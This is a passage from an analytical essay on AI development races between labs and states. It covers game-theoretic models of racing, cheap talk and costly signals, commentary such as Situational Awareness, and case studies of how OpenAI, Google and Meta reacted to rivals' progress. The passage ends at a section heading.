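The expected loss from disaster is the same whether or not a player leads, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever $\pi V>I$. With $I=1$ and $\pi=0.8$, a player deploys once the prize is worth 1.25. But deploying breaks even only when the prize reaches 3.75 if the disaster loss $D$ is 10, or 26.25 if $D$ is 100. The paper calls the range between the deployment and break-even thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

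A higher disaster cost can even encourage a player to deploy if it thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With no disaster cost, it will deploy only for a prize of at least 1.25. At a cost of 10, a prize of 0.63 is enough. At a cost of 20, it will deploy for no prize at all to prevent its rival from going first.

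In the model, the size of the disaster cancels out because a player expects that if it waits, the rival will deploy at the same moment. If waiting might instead mean that nobody deployed for a while, safety research could continue, disaster would become less likely, and its size would matter again. The paper explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as given, not as something a player can influence.

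A lab that is certain its rival won't wait has little reason to wait, even if it learns that the danger is greater than it thought. This resembles the low-trust case in Fudenberg and Koh. The same news could matter a great deal to a lab that thinks its rival might respond to a pause.

### What a public signal could change

Public information could help the firms in *Racing to Ruin* detect sooner whether a rival has stopped. For instance, an outside body could confirm within days that a lab had stopped training. Faster detection would help labs that trust each other, but a modest gain in speed might only encourage labs with little trust to wait for proof.

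A public commitment could also raise trust. Suppose trust is 8.3%, news of whether a rival has stopped takes two years to arrive, and a lab makes a commitment that a willing lab is twice as likely to make as an unwilling one. Trust rises to 15%, which moves the labs from the low zone to the intermediate zone. If unwilling labs are just as likely to make the commitment, trust doesn't change.

In the intermediate zone, a signal can also select between equilibria. Willing firms can stop together, but only if they expect to do so on the same day. A public proposal that named a date could create that expectation even if it contained no new information about the danger or the rival's character. In the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a public signal could likewise lead each firm to expect pacing instead of racing.

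In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the useful signals are about a rival's speed. Reliable evidence that a rival is years from being able to deploy removes the pressure to go first, so a lab can take its time. Evidence that the rival is close increases that pressure and can set off a final sprint. Verification could therefore calm the race for years and then make its last stage more dangerous.

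### Two identical firms that agree about the danger

Trust is harder to achieve with more than two labs. The danger in *Racing to Ruin* depends on whoever is furthest ahead, so a pause fails if even one capable lab keeps going. If a lab has four such rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop, it should put the chance that all four are willing at 41%.

Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms have identical profit functions and top speeds, although one firm can be ahead. When one is, the leader in the pacing strategy waits while the follower races to catch up. A commentator who saw the follower racing might conclude that cooperation had failed, and a leader who believed the commentator might stop waiting. Real labs also differ in funding and computing power, and a leader might not wait for a follower that could overtake it.

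Everyone in these models knows the hazard, but real labs disagree about it. In the benchmark above, a lab that estimates the hazard at 0.05 would race even if its rival estimated it at 0.2 and was pacing.

It also matters whether the danger ends when the labs stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays as dangerous as it was when development stopped. A firm is then restrained by how much danger the next step would add, because it has to live with the existing danger anyway. The hazard in this section's first example, which grows at a steady rate of 0.4, would no longer stop the race at any point. A warning that today's systems are already dangerous could even backfire if labs believed they couldn't undo the danger by stopping.

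None of the three models includes a government as a separate player. A government could inspect labs, which would shorten the delay before rivals learned of a stop. It could also fine a developer for deploying without a safety certificate, and because only that developer would bear the penalty, it wouldn't cancel out the way a shared disaster does. But a government that feared losing to another country might forbid its labs to stop, and rivals would then be right to treat those labs as the type that never stops.

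## When companies and commentators speak in order to change what rivals believe

In the first section's stag hunt, a lab that races earns 2 if its rival pauses and nothing if its rival also races. Even a lab determined to race therefore wants its rival to pause, and it may promise to pause in the hope that its rival will. Such a promise is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and making it does not lower the lab's payoff. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that communication is particularly difficult in a stag hunt for this reason.

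Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that cheap talk can sometimes prevent an arms race. They modeled a situation in which an arms race is certain without communication, although hardly anyone wants one, and then let the players talk.

### How a few committed racers make a race certain

Their players are two governments deciding whether to build new weapons, but the same model can describe two labs deciding whether to race. If both labs pause, each gets 0. A lab that pauses while its rival races loses $d$. A lab that races loses $c$, which might include the risk of an accident and employee resignations, and gains $\mu$ if its rival pauses. Each lab knows its own $c$ but not its rival's. The two values are independent, so a lab can't infer its rival's $c$ from its own, unlike in the global games of the second section, where labs had noisy estimates of one shared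 danger.

A lab that expects its rival to race with probability $p$ prefers to race if

$$c < (1-p)\mu + pd.$$

Suppose $d=10$, $\mu=0.08$, and a lab's cost $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Labs with a cost below 0.08 race whatever their rival does, but they make up only 1% of labs. The 1% chance of facing one makes labs with a cost below 0.18 race as well, which raises the share to 2.2%. Labs with slightly higher costs then have to allow for that 2.2%. Five rounds of this reasoning take the share to 11%, ten take it to 40%, and after fourteen every lab races.

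The race is certain if $F(c)\,d \ge c$ for every possible cost, where $F(c)$ is the share of labs with a cost of $c$ or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds when labs are very unsure what their rivals are like, as in the example, and fails when low costs are rare enough.

The labs must also be unsure of each other's costs. If everyone knew one lab's cost, and that cost was above 0.18, there would be an equilibrium in which that lab and any rival outside the committed 1% paused. Credible evidence about just one lab could therefore make a joint pause possible again.

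### Why anyone believes the messages

In a variant of the model, each lab publicly announces "dove" or "hawk" before it decides whether to race. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which only labs of intermediate toughness say "hawk". Having all the tough labs say "hawk" and the gentle ones say "dove" doesn't prevent the race, because the toughest labs would rather pass as doves.

In the example, the 14% of labs with the lowest costs are very tough, the next 6% are fairly tough, and the remaining 80% are normal. Very tough and normal labs say "dove", while fairly tough labs say "hawk". If both labs say "dove", normal labs pause and very tough labs race. If both say "hawk", both pause, because each has revealed that it isn't one of the very tough labs, which always race. If the messages differ, both race.

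The table shows what three labs could expect from each strategy.

| Lab's cost of racing | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then race | Say "dove" and mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very tough) | −0.47 | **−0.44** | −1.42 |
| 1.3 (fairly tough) | **−1.23** | −1.24 | −1.47 |
| 6 (normal) | −5.65 | −5.94 | **−1.74** |

The very tough lab will race anyway and just wants its rival to pause, which is much more likely if it says "dove" (80%) than if it says "hawk" (6%). The normal lab loses so much from racing that it accepts a 14% chance of pausing alone. The fairly tough lab mainly wants to do whatever its rival does, and saying "hawk" guarantees that. This is only slightly better for it than lying here, but no lab does better by switching to another message.

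After two "dove" messages, each lab puts the chance that the other will race at 15%, which makes racing worthwhile only for labs with a cost below 1.55. The lowest cost among the normal labs is 1.58, so they pause. Without the messages, the fairly tough labs would have been the next to race out of fear, and the normal labs would have followed. The messages prevent this because the fairly tough labs identify themselves by saying "hawk".

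Talk works better when committed racers are rarer. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and lowers $\mu$.

| Labs that would race whatever happens | Both pause | Only one pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Without messages, both labs would race in every row.

The middle column shows the drawback of this arrangement. Baliga and Sjöström point out that whenever talk prevents a race that would otherwise be certain, committed aggressors will sometimes exploit peaceful opponents, as Hitler did by signing a naval accord in 1935 that he didn't intend to keep. Talk also can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone is a committed racer. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

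This is hard to apply to AI labs, mainly because the labs would need to agree on what the messages mean. Few executives would take a rival's belligerent speech as a sign that it was open to a deal. Baliga and Sjöström do give Ronald Reagan as an example of such a hawk. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

### How an outsider can provoke a race

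In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), a third party speaks while the two sides stay silent, whereas in *Arms Races and Negotiations* only the two sides speak. The third party is close to one side and knows how willing its leader is to fight. Everyone knows he wants that leader to be aggressive and the other side to back down. All he can do is make a public statement.

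Suppose costs are now equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, with $d=6$ and $\mu=2$, so some labs would never race. Without an outsider, each lab races if its cost is below 3.33, which happens a third of the time. Lab A's cost is 4, so it would pause. Then a commentator with friends at Lab A publishes something inflammatory. Lab B takes this as a sign that Lab A is about to race, so it races too unless its own cost is above 6. Lab B is now 60% likely to race, so Lab A prefers to race if its cost is below 4.4. Lab A therefore races, as Lab B feared.

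The commentator speaks only if Lab A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. Below that range Lab A would race anyway, and above it he couldn't persuade Lab A to race, so speaking would only make Lab B more aggressive. His silence also raises Lab B's chance of racing, from 33% to 35%, because Lab B infers that Lab A isn't one of the waverers, which would have paused without him. With him present, the overall chance that both labs pause falls from 44% to 36%, and the chance that both race rises from 11% to 18%. Both labs would be better off without him, however tough they were.

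Rival labs can't just agree to ignore a commentator who provokes them. Each lab wants the other to stay calm, whatever it plans to do itself, so a lab's proposal to stay calm isn't evidence that it will. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't react to a provocation may look weak and lose support at home.

A provocation works only under certain conditions:

- Each side must want to race more when it expects the other to race. If a rival's racing would make a lab back down, a hawkish commentator has no influence.
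- The statement must be public, because it influences Lab A by frightening Lab B.
- Lab B must think that the commentator knows something about Lab A.
- Lab A must be undecided. A commentator who guesses wrong about this can cause Lab B to race while Lab A pauses.

The model is discouraging for peace campaigners. In a stag hunt, a known pacifist would send the calming message whatever he knew, so neither side learns anything from it. This result applies only to statements that require no sacrifice and contain no evidence, so it doesn't cover a campaigner who publishes a new safety finding.

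### Commentary about the race

Researchers worried about race talk well before today's chatbots. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. They worried about developers cutting corners on safety and about conflict between states, and they explored other ways to frame AI development that might encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the "AI arms race" narrative mistaken and warned that the narrative itself created new risks.

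In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task, began as a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he considers it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that the two countries weren't yet racing for that advantage when Americans began to say they were. If he is right, believing the story could still have started the race.

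*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known version of that story. He wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive, that China had a clear path to putting up a serious fight, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." He was telling readers that the race was highly decisive and might be close, and in the fourth section's race models, labs take the least care under that combination. He proposed a deal with China, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. American labs seeking money and political support stood to gain if people believed him, as did investors in AI. Aschenbrenner himself had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

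Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A call to race implies that someone else is racing or soon will be. Such a programme would benefit AI companies and data centre owners, who would be its natural contractors, and officials who wanted a tougher policy on China.

The commission fits the 2012 model better than Aschenbrenner does, because a reader in Beijing could reasonably think that an official body knew how Washington was leaning. In the model, a provocation also shows that the leader is undecided, since a leader already committed to racing would not need urging. Chinese officials could therefore have taken the recommendation as a sign that the United States was undecided and still concluded that it was about to race.

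AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also features a race between the two countries, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that its authors predict the race without endorsing it. The scenario has two endings. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical commentary, safety regulation leads to a beneficial AGI in "Slowdown", while "Race" ends with AI dominating the galaxy. People who want regulation gain if readers take the danger seriously. But a lab can cite the same scenario to persuade investors that AGI is close, and an executive may remember the fast Chinese competitor better than the warning.

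The evidence that these texts changed what developers expect is indirect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe *Situational Awareness* as reportedly influential in US policy circles, and the title of the US government's AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race". Both facts are about officials, but developers use the same language. OpenAI argued that certain regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". However, a company that wants lighter regulation has reason to talk like this whatever it believes about China.

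At least one lab had a similar idea before Aschenbrenner's essay. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The essay may still have spread or strengthened this expectation elsewhere. Better evidence of the essay's influence would be a lab's internal forecasts of its rivals' progress from before and after publication, or Chinese planning documents that cited American commentary.

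### The reply that the race is real

The main reply to this criticism is that China really is competing, and the commentators are only reporting it. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI his company's primary objective. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy" among companies and states. If a rival is going to race anyway, keeping quiet about it leaves everyone else unprepared.

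This is a good argument against calling all competition with China a fiction. It is a weaker argument that China is racing to build AGI first, since a country can aim to lead in AI by putting it into factories and phones. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Alibaba's ambitions matter more to a rival lab than to a government because Alibaba is a developer, but one company's goal does not amount to a national programme.

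Believing in a race can also help cause one. Suppose a lab in the first section's stag hunt is 70% sure that its rival will pause, just above the two-thirds it needs to pause itself. An essay lowers its confidence to 60%, so it starts to race. The rival notices and races too, which makes the essay look accurate. Evidence of a race in 2026 therefore can't settle whether commentators were right in 2024. Settling that would require knowing what Chinese developers were planning before they could have reacted to American commentary.

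A weakness of the self-fulfilling argument is that it assumes the labs were willing to hold back. If they were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would have raced without any encouragement, and the commentary only gave them a respectable reason for doing so.

### Why a price makes a statement believable

Statements that are free to make can still have harmful consequences. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm. He finds that an adversary's cheap talk can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. States that come to see another as hostile may build arms or realign their alliances. Similarly, a lab that hears a hostile boast can buy more chips or lobby against the boaster.

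Other signals cost something directly. Let $G$ be what a lab gains if its rivals believe that it will hold back. An act separates sincere labs from insincere ones if

$$\text{cost to a sincere lab} < G < \text{cost to an insincere lab}.$$

Suppose $G$, the gain from being believed, is 10, and a lab postpones a finished model by three months. A sincere lab loses only 5, because it had planned to spend most of that time on testing anyway, while a lab that wants to race loses 15 and so wouldn't delay just to be believed. If each lab could instead give 8 to safety research, both would do it, and rivals would learn nothing, because a gesture is convincing only if an insincere lab would lose more by making it than it would gain by being believed.

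Real signals rarely separate sincere labs from insincere ones perfectly. If a lab is 40% sure that its rival is sincere, and the rival then does something that 90% of sincere labs and 25% of insincere ones would do, the lab should become 71% sure. That would be enough to justify pausing in the first section's stag hunt, if sincere labs pause and insincere ones race.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes four types of costly signal. The examples for labs here are illustrative.

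| Type | How the sender pays | Example for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It suffers later if it breaks a public commitment | Promising customers a refund if it skips a safety test |
| Sunk costs | It pays at the start and can't recover the money | Building a testing facility |
| Installment costs | It keeps paying for as long as the commitment lasts | Letting inspectors track its use of chips every month |
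| Reducible costs | It pays at the start but can earn the money back through later conduct | Redesigning a model so that people can understand it better |

A single act can be two types of signal at once. Slantchev (2004) analyses military mobilisation, which a state must pay for whether or not it fights, and which also raises its chance of winning a war. Similarly, a lab that buys a huge number of chips has spent the money and is better placed to race, so rivals have reason to believe that it will. Signals of restraint are harder to find, because to send one a lab has to give up something that would have helped it race.

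The CSET report cites Anthropic as its example of restraint by a company. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable one, and probably lost customers by waiting. However, outsiders couldn't easily tell how finished Claude was, and a lab whose product wasn't ready could also have said it was waiting for safety reasons.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines how such acts come to have meaning. Rosenstock defines "beneficence signaling" as any way developers express that their technology and methods are good for society, including things they visibly do or fail to do. She starts with a simple game in which one player sees the result of a coin toss and sends one of two messages to another player, who has to guess the result. The messages mean nothing at first. If both players gain from a correct guess,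 they keep whichever pairing of messages and results happens to work, and the messages acquire meanings over many rounds.

Signaling between AI labs can fail because the sender may gain when a rival draws the wrong conclusion. Rosenstock argues that a stated commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't. She therefore asks how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. Companies can send easy signals without changing their conduct, but harder ones may be incompatible with staying competitive. Signals can also become less reliable over time, because once companies know that an audit earns them trust, they have a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

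### Boasts and silence

Labs also have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Seeming impossible to catch may discourage rivals from spending more, and it helps a lab raise money. Anthropic's pitch to investors is an example of the fundraising motive, although the company may have sincerely believed it.

Exaggeration by a lab that is behind can be more dangerous. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader may take less care if it thinks its lead has shrunk. A follower may persuade investors that it has almost caught up, perhaps only to close a funding round. If the leader believes this too, it may cut back on safety even though its true lead hasn't changed.

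Rivals can learn to discount exaggerated claims, but this doesn't make labs honest. If everyone knows that labs overstate their progress by two months, a lab that tells the truth will seem two months behind where it really is. It then has to exaggerate too, even though nobody is fooled.

A lab's silence can be informative if it could easily have proved something good about itself. Suppose each lab has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and can publish it at no cost. If all the labs stayed silent, rivals would assume each had a score of 50, so every lab above 50 would publish. Rivals would then assume that a silent lab had a score of about 25, so every lab above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has no reason to publish.

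Rivals can infer less from a lab's silence about its capabilities. The lab could be behind, or it could be well ahead and hiding a strong result to protect its methods or avoid alarming a rival. Silence also reveals less when the lab may have had nothing to report. Baliga and Sjöström similarly find that the silence of the outsider in their model is less worrying when he may know nothing. If a lab published safety tests with its last five models, omitting them for the sixth is more informative than silence from a lab that has never published any.

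### Three questions to ask about a signal

A reader can judge most signals by asking what the sender gives up by sending them, who can check them, and whether an insincere developer would have done the same.

| Signal | What did it cost? | Who can check it? | Would an insincere lab do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay supporting a slower pace, like those of September 2026 | Little, unless investors object | Nobody can check the intention | Yes |
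| A claim to investors of an unbeatable lead | Little, until it proves false | Investors, in part and later | Yes |
| A launch postponed for testing | Lost sales | Outsiders can see the delay but not the reason | Yes, if the model wasn't ready |
| Inspectors with access to training runs | Secrecy, and the chance to race unseen | The inspectors | Probably not, if they can publish what they find |

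These questions help readers judge whether a developer means what it says, but not how much a statement will change what others do. The commentator in the 2012 model loses nothing by speaking, nobody can check what he knows, and everyone is aware that he wants a race. He can still start one because each lab expects the other to react.

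## How AI developers have responded to news of a rival's progress

In the models, a boast or an inflammatory essay can start a race only because labs react to what they hear. Finding out whether real labs react requires looking at particular decisions to establish what the lab learned about its rival, what its leaders then believed, what they changed, and what else could explain the change. Few decisions are documented well enough to establish all four. The best evidence of what leaders believed is a private message written before the decision. Remarks on launch day are weaker evidence because they are also advertising, and interviews given years later are weaker because the speaker already knows how things turned out.

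### OpenAI's early fear of DeepMind

OpenAI's early emails come closest to that standard. They became public mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he co-founded. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in order. OpenAI (2024) also published some itself to defend its side of the case. Because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, the emails are mostly about money and control, and many passages are redacted.

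The rival in these emails is DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. OpenAI launched that December. A belief about a rival therefore helps explain why the company exists, but Altman didn't mention any recent advance by DeepMind in the email. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk, in court in 2026, traced OpenAI's story to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". In the terms of the race models, the founders worried more about how bad it would be if Google won than about how far ahead Google was.

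The clearest reaction to news came on launch day. Altman told Musk that morning that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer the next day, and he suggested raising all their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A later email in *OpenAI Email Archives* from Greg Brockman, another co-founder, confirms that OpenAI raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked the team to promise to ignore counteroffers. The emails document the news, the belief and the raise, which all came within about a day. OpenAI might have had to pay more before long anyway, since Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, but the timing and the promise suggest that the expected DeepMind offers prompted the raise. Because the decision was about pay, it isn't evidence of how such news affects safety.

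In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted more urgency and, within six to nine months, a result that would make talented people take notice. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. When Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to go higher or "get whipped by Deepmind", and Brockman agreed.

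Musk also offered a general rule that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." Following it may be sensible when a lab is deciding how hard to recruit, but it is dangerous when the lab is deciding how careful to be. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that believes its lead is half its true size may take only half as much care. If two rival labs both follow Musk's rule, each may believe it is behind.

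### When the news was only one reason among several

Later emails are harder to interpret because they mix competition with OpenAI's own needs. In June 2017, in an email that OpenAI published, Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, within two months. OpenAI couldn't otherwise finish its own projects, including a program that played the video game Dota 2, but he also discussed how many chips a lab needed to stay competitive. A month later, he made a request that looks like a reaction to Google. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

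Nine days after the July estimate, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He suggested that it might be "another reason to change course", and Brockman agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018. The article was a further argument for a change they were already considering. The week before, Brockman had reported a conversation in which he and Musk doubted that a non-profit was still the right structure.

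The fastest reaction to a rival's progress in *OpenAI Email Archives* took 42 minutes. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure. Musk then wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed to do something dramatic. By the next day he thought Tesla was the only way to compete with Google, and he left OpenAI's board in February.

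This is roughly the risk in Morris and Shin's model, where a crude public number has a large effect on someone. But Musk's departure shouldn't be attributed to the chart, because he had fallen out with his co-founders over control of the company four months earlier and had threatened to stop funding it.

OpenAI eventually got the money through a "capped-profit" company, created in March 2019, which limited what investors could earn. In the draft announcement, OpenAI explained that investment in computing power was growing exponentially across the field and that it would need many billions of dollars. Rivals' spending was clearly part of the reason, but OpenAI had also learned from its own experiments how much computing power it needed. Its own results changed beliefs about AGI too. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that the Dota program's rapid improvement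 was making people there worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

### A famous victory with no visible effect

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. This was probably the most widely reported advance in AI up to then, but the published emails contain no reaction to it. The next email in the collection, sent six days after the last game, is about a magazine interview. Brockman suggested telling the magazine that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, which was already OpenAI's policy. Later emails mention AlphaGo only in passing, once for the number of GPUs it used and once as evidence for a training method.

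Perhaps the victory changed nothing because OpenAI's leaders already expected it. DeepMind had announced in late January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and Musk's anxious emails about DeepMind followed within four weeks. He didn't mention Go in the legible parts, so the connection is a guess. Alternatively, people at OpenAI may have discussed the victory a great deal that month, in emails that the lawyers didn't need for the case.

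AI developers probably carry on as before after a rival's launch much more often than the record suggests, because newspapers don't report it when they do. Newspapers do report it when a company declares an emergency, so any list of famous reactions overstates how often labs react.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, Google's review council for advanced technology met to discuss the company's AI plans. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported, based on memos and audio obtained by the New York Times, that Google had reassigned several departments to AI products by the third week. In January 2023 the New York Times published a fuller account, reprinted by Khaleej Times, based on a slide presentation and people who knew of the plans. It reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,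 had declared a "code red", that the company's founders had returned for meetings, and that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The council reviewed products that Google already expected to show at its conference in May, and a small number of people could already use Google's chatbot, LaMDA. Besides OpenAI, Google faced threats from two start-ups that already offered search by chatbot and from Microsoft, which was working on a version for Bing.

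Unusually, Pichai has also said what Google would have done without ChatGPT. He said in 2025, as NDTV reported, that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. He said the chatbot still had many issues and wasn't yet at a level people would have accepted from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT brought forward a launch that would have happened anyway. He has a reason to say this, because "a few months" makes Google look both careful and not far behind. But his account agrees with reporting from the time, such as Prakash (2023), which described ChatGPT as having forced Google to rush its own chatbot to market.

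Google learned from ChatGPT that the public would happily use a chatbot that made things up, and that a rival was willing to release one. It can't have learned much about what language models could do, because it already had one of its own. The first lesson was about customers, and a lab that learns it can sell a product earlier than it thought has a reason to hurry even if it doesn't fear falling behind. This makes the Google case harder to interpret as evidence about racing than it first appears.

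According to a presentation that the New York Times saw, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Teams developing AI would be able to do their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing the technology. It still gave priority to accuracy and safety in search, but for other products it planned to curb problems such as hateful content rather than prevent them. By Google's own analysis, its tools were already worse than OpenAI's at detecting such content.

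This is the best evidence in any of the five cases that a rival's progress led a lab to take less care. But the evidence is slides describing plans to accept more risk, and these don't show how much the lab cut testing for any product.

### OpenAI and Meta after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that publishes career advice and podcasts about AI risk, R1 rivaled the best American models and reportedly needed only a fraction of their computing power. A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

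Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later, on 31 January, OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini. It had said in December, a month before R1, that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so this release was on schedule, though OpenAI may have hurried other products.

There is better evidence that R1 led to a smaller change, in how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI shows. OpenAI had hidden most of its reasoning models' step-by-step working, while R1 displayed its own in full. In a public question-and-answer session on the day o3-mini launched, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show much more, and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI did so within a week, although customers had wanted more visible reasoning before R1 existed. Altman also said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of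 history about sharing its models, though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the top priority. OpenAI published two downloadable models that August.

Meta had more to fear, because it also gave its models away and R1 had outperformed them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had set up several "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors at the end of January that Meta would adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, but that it was too early to know how they would affect spending. A few days earlier, Meta had announced that it would invest $60 to $65 billion in 2025, far more than the year before. That announcement came four days after R1's release, but a budget of that size takes longer than that to plan. The same is true of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced the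 day after the release.

DeepSeek's R1 could have led American labs to spend less, because good models now seemed cheaper to build than they had assumed, or to spend more, because a rival was closer than they had thought. OpenAI's Sam Altman said computing power now mattered more than ever, and Meta kept to its budget. Both companies had already committed to enormous spending, so it would have been awkward for them to conclude that they should spend less.

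### OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. About two weeks later, OpenAI declared a "code red", three years after Google had declared its own. According to press accounts of an internal memo that Fortune (2025) summarised, Altman told staff that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would focus on improving the chatbot and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising.

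The memo is good evidence of what Altman wanted his staff to believe. A chief executive usually believes something close to that himself, though he might exaggerate a threat to make people work harder. The memo also clearly changed OpenAI's priorities, but its effect on the race is unclear. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo, so the model must have been nearly finished when the memo was sent. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. The delay to OpenAI's advertising project was also short, since the company announced in January that it would start testing advertisements.

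Moving engineers from advertising to product quality doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI is taking less care, and accounts of its memo include nothing like Google's plan to accept more risk. But the leak made the memo a public signal that OpenAI was worried.

### The forecasters OpenAI asked about GPT-4

Long before this, OpenAI had considered how its own launches might affect rivals. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied GPT-4 in March 2023, has a short section on "acceleration risk", meaning the risk that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

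To learn more, OpenAI recruited forecasters chosen for their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI's system card describes the approach as experimental and omits the number of forecasters, the indicators used and how large an effect the forecasters expected.

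A separate evaluation found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products there. It also listed factors that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies and the knowledge scientists pass on to one another.

OpenAI published these findings on the day it launched GPT-4, so it did not wait the further six months. It also demonstrated the model in a live broadcast, so the launch was not quiet. According to the system card, OpenAI had learned from recent launches that saying little has limited effect when people can easily try a striking new ability themselves, which is a reason to doubt that a quieter launch would have helped. OpenAI probably had in mind ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest research preview.

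The study shows that OpenAI knew some good forecasters expected the company to speed up a race, though critics sometimes cite it as proof that OpenAI knew it was doing so. Nobody can check the forecasters' predictions about the longer delay, because it never happened. If they also made predictions about the actual launch, OpenAI could score those, and publishing the indicators would be an easy way to learn whether such forecasts are reliable. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the system card how it weighed the forecast against its reasons for launching, which included learning from real use. The episode does show that a lab can identify a way to slow its rivals, at some sacrifice to itself, and still decline to use it.

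### Safety rules that depend on rivals

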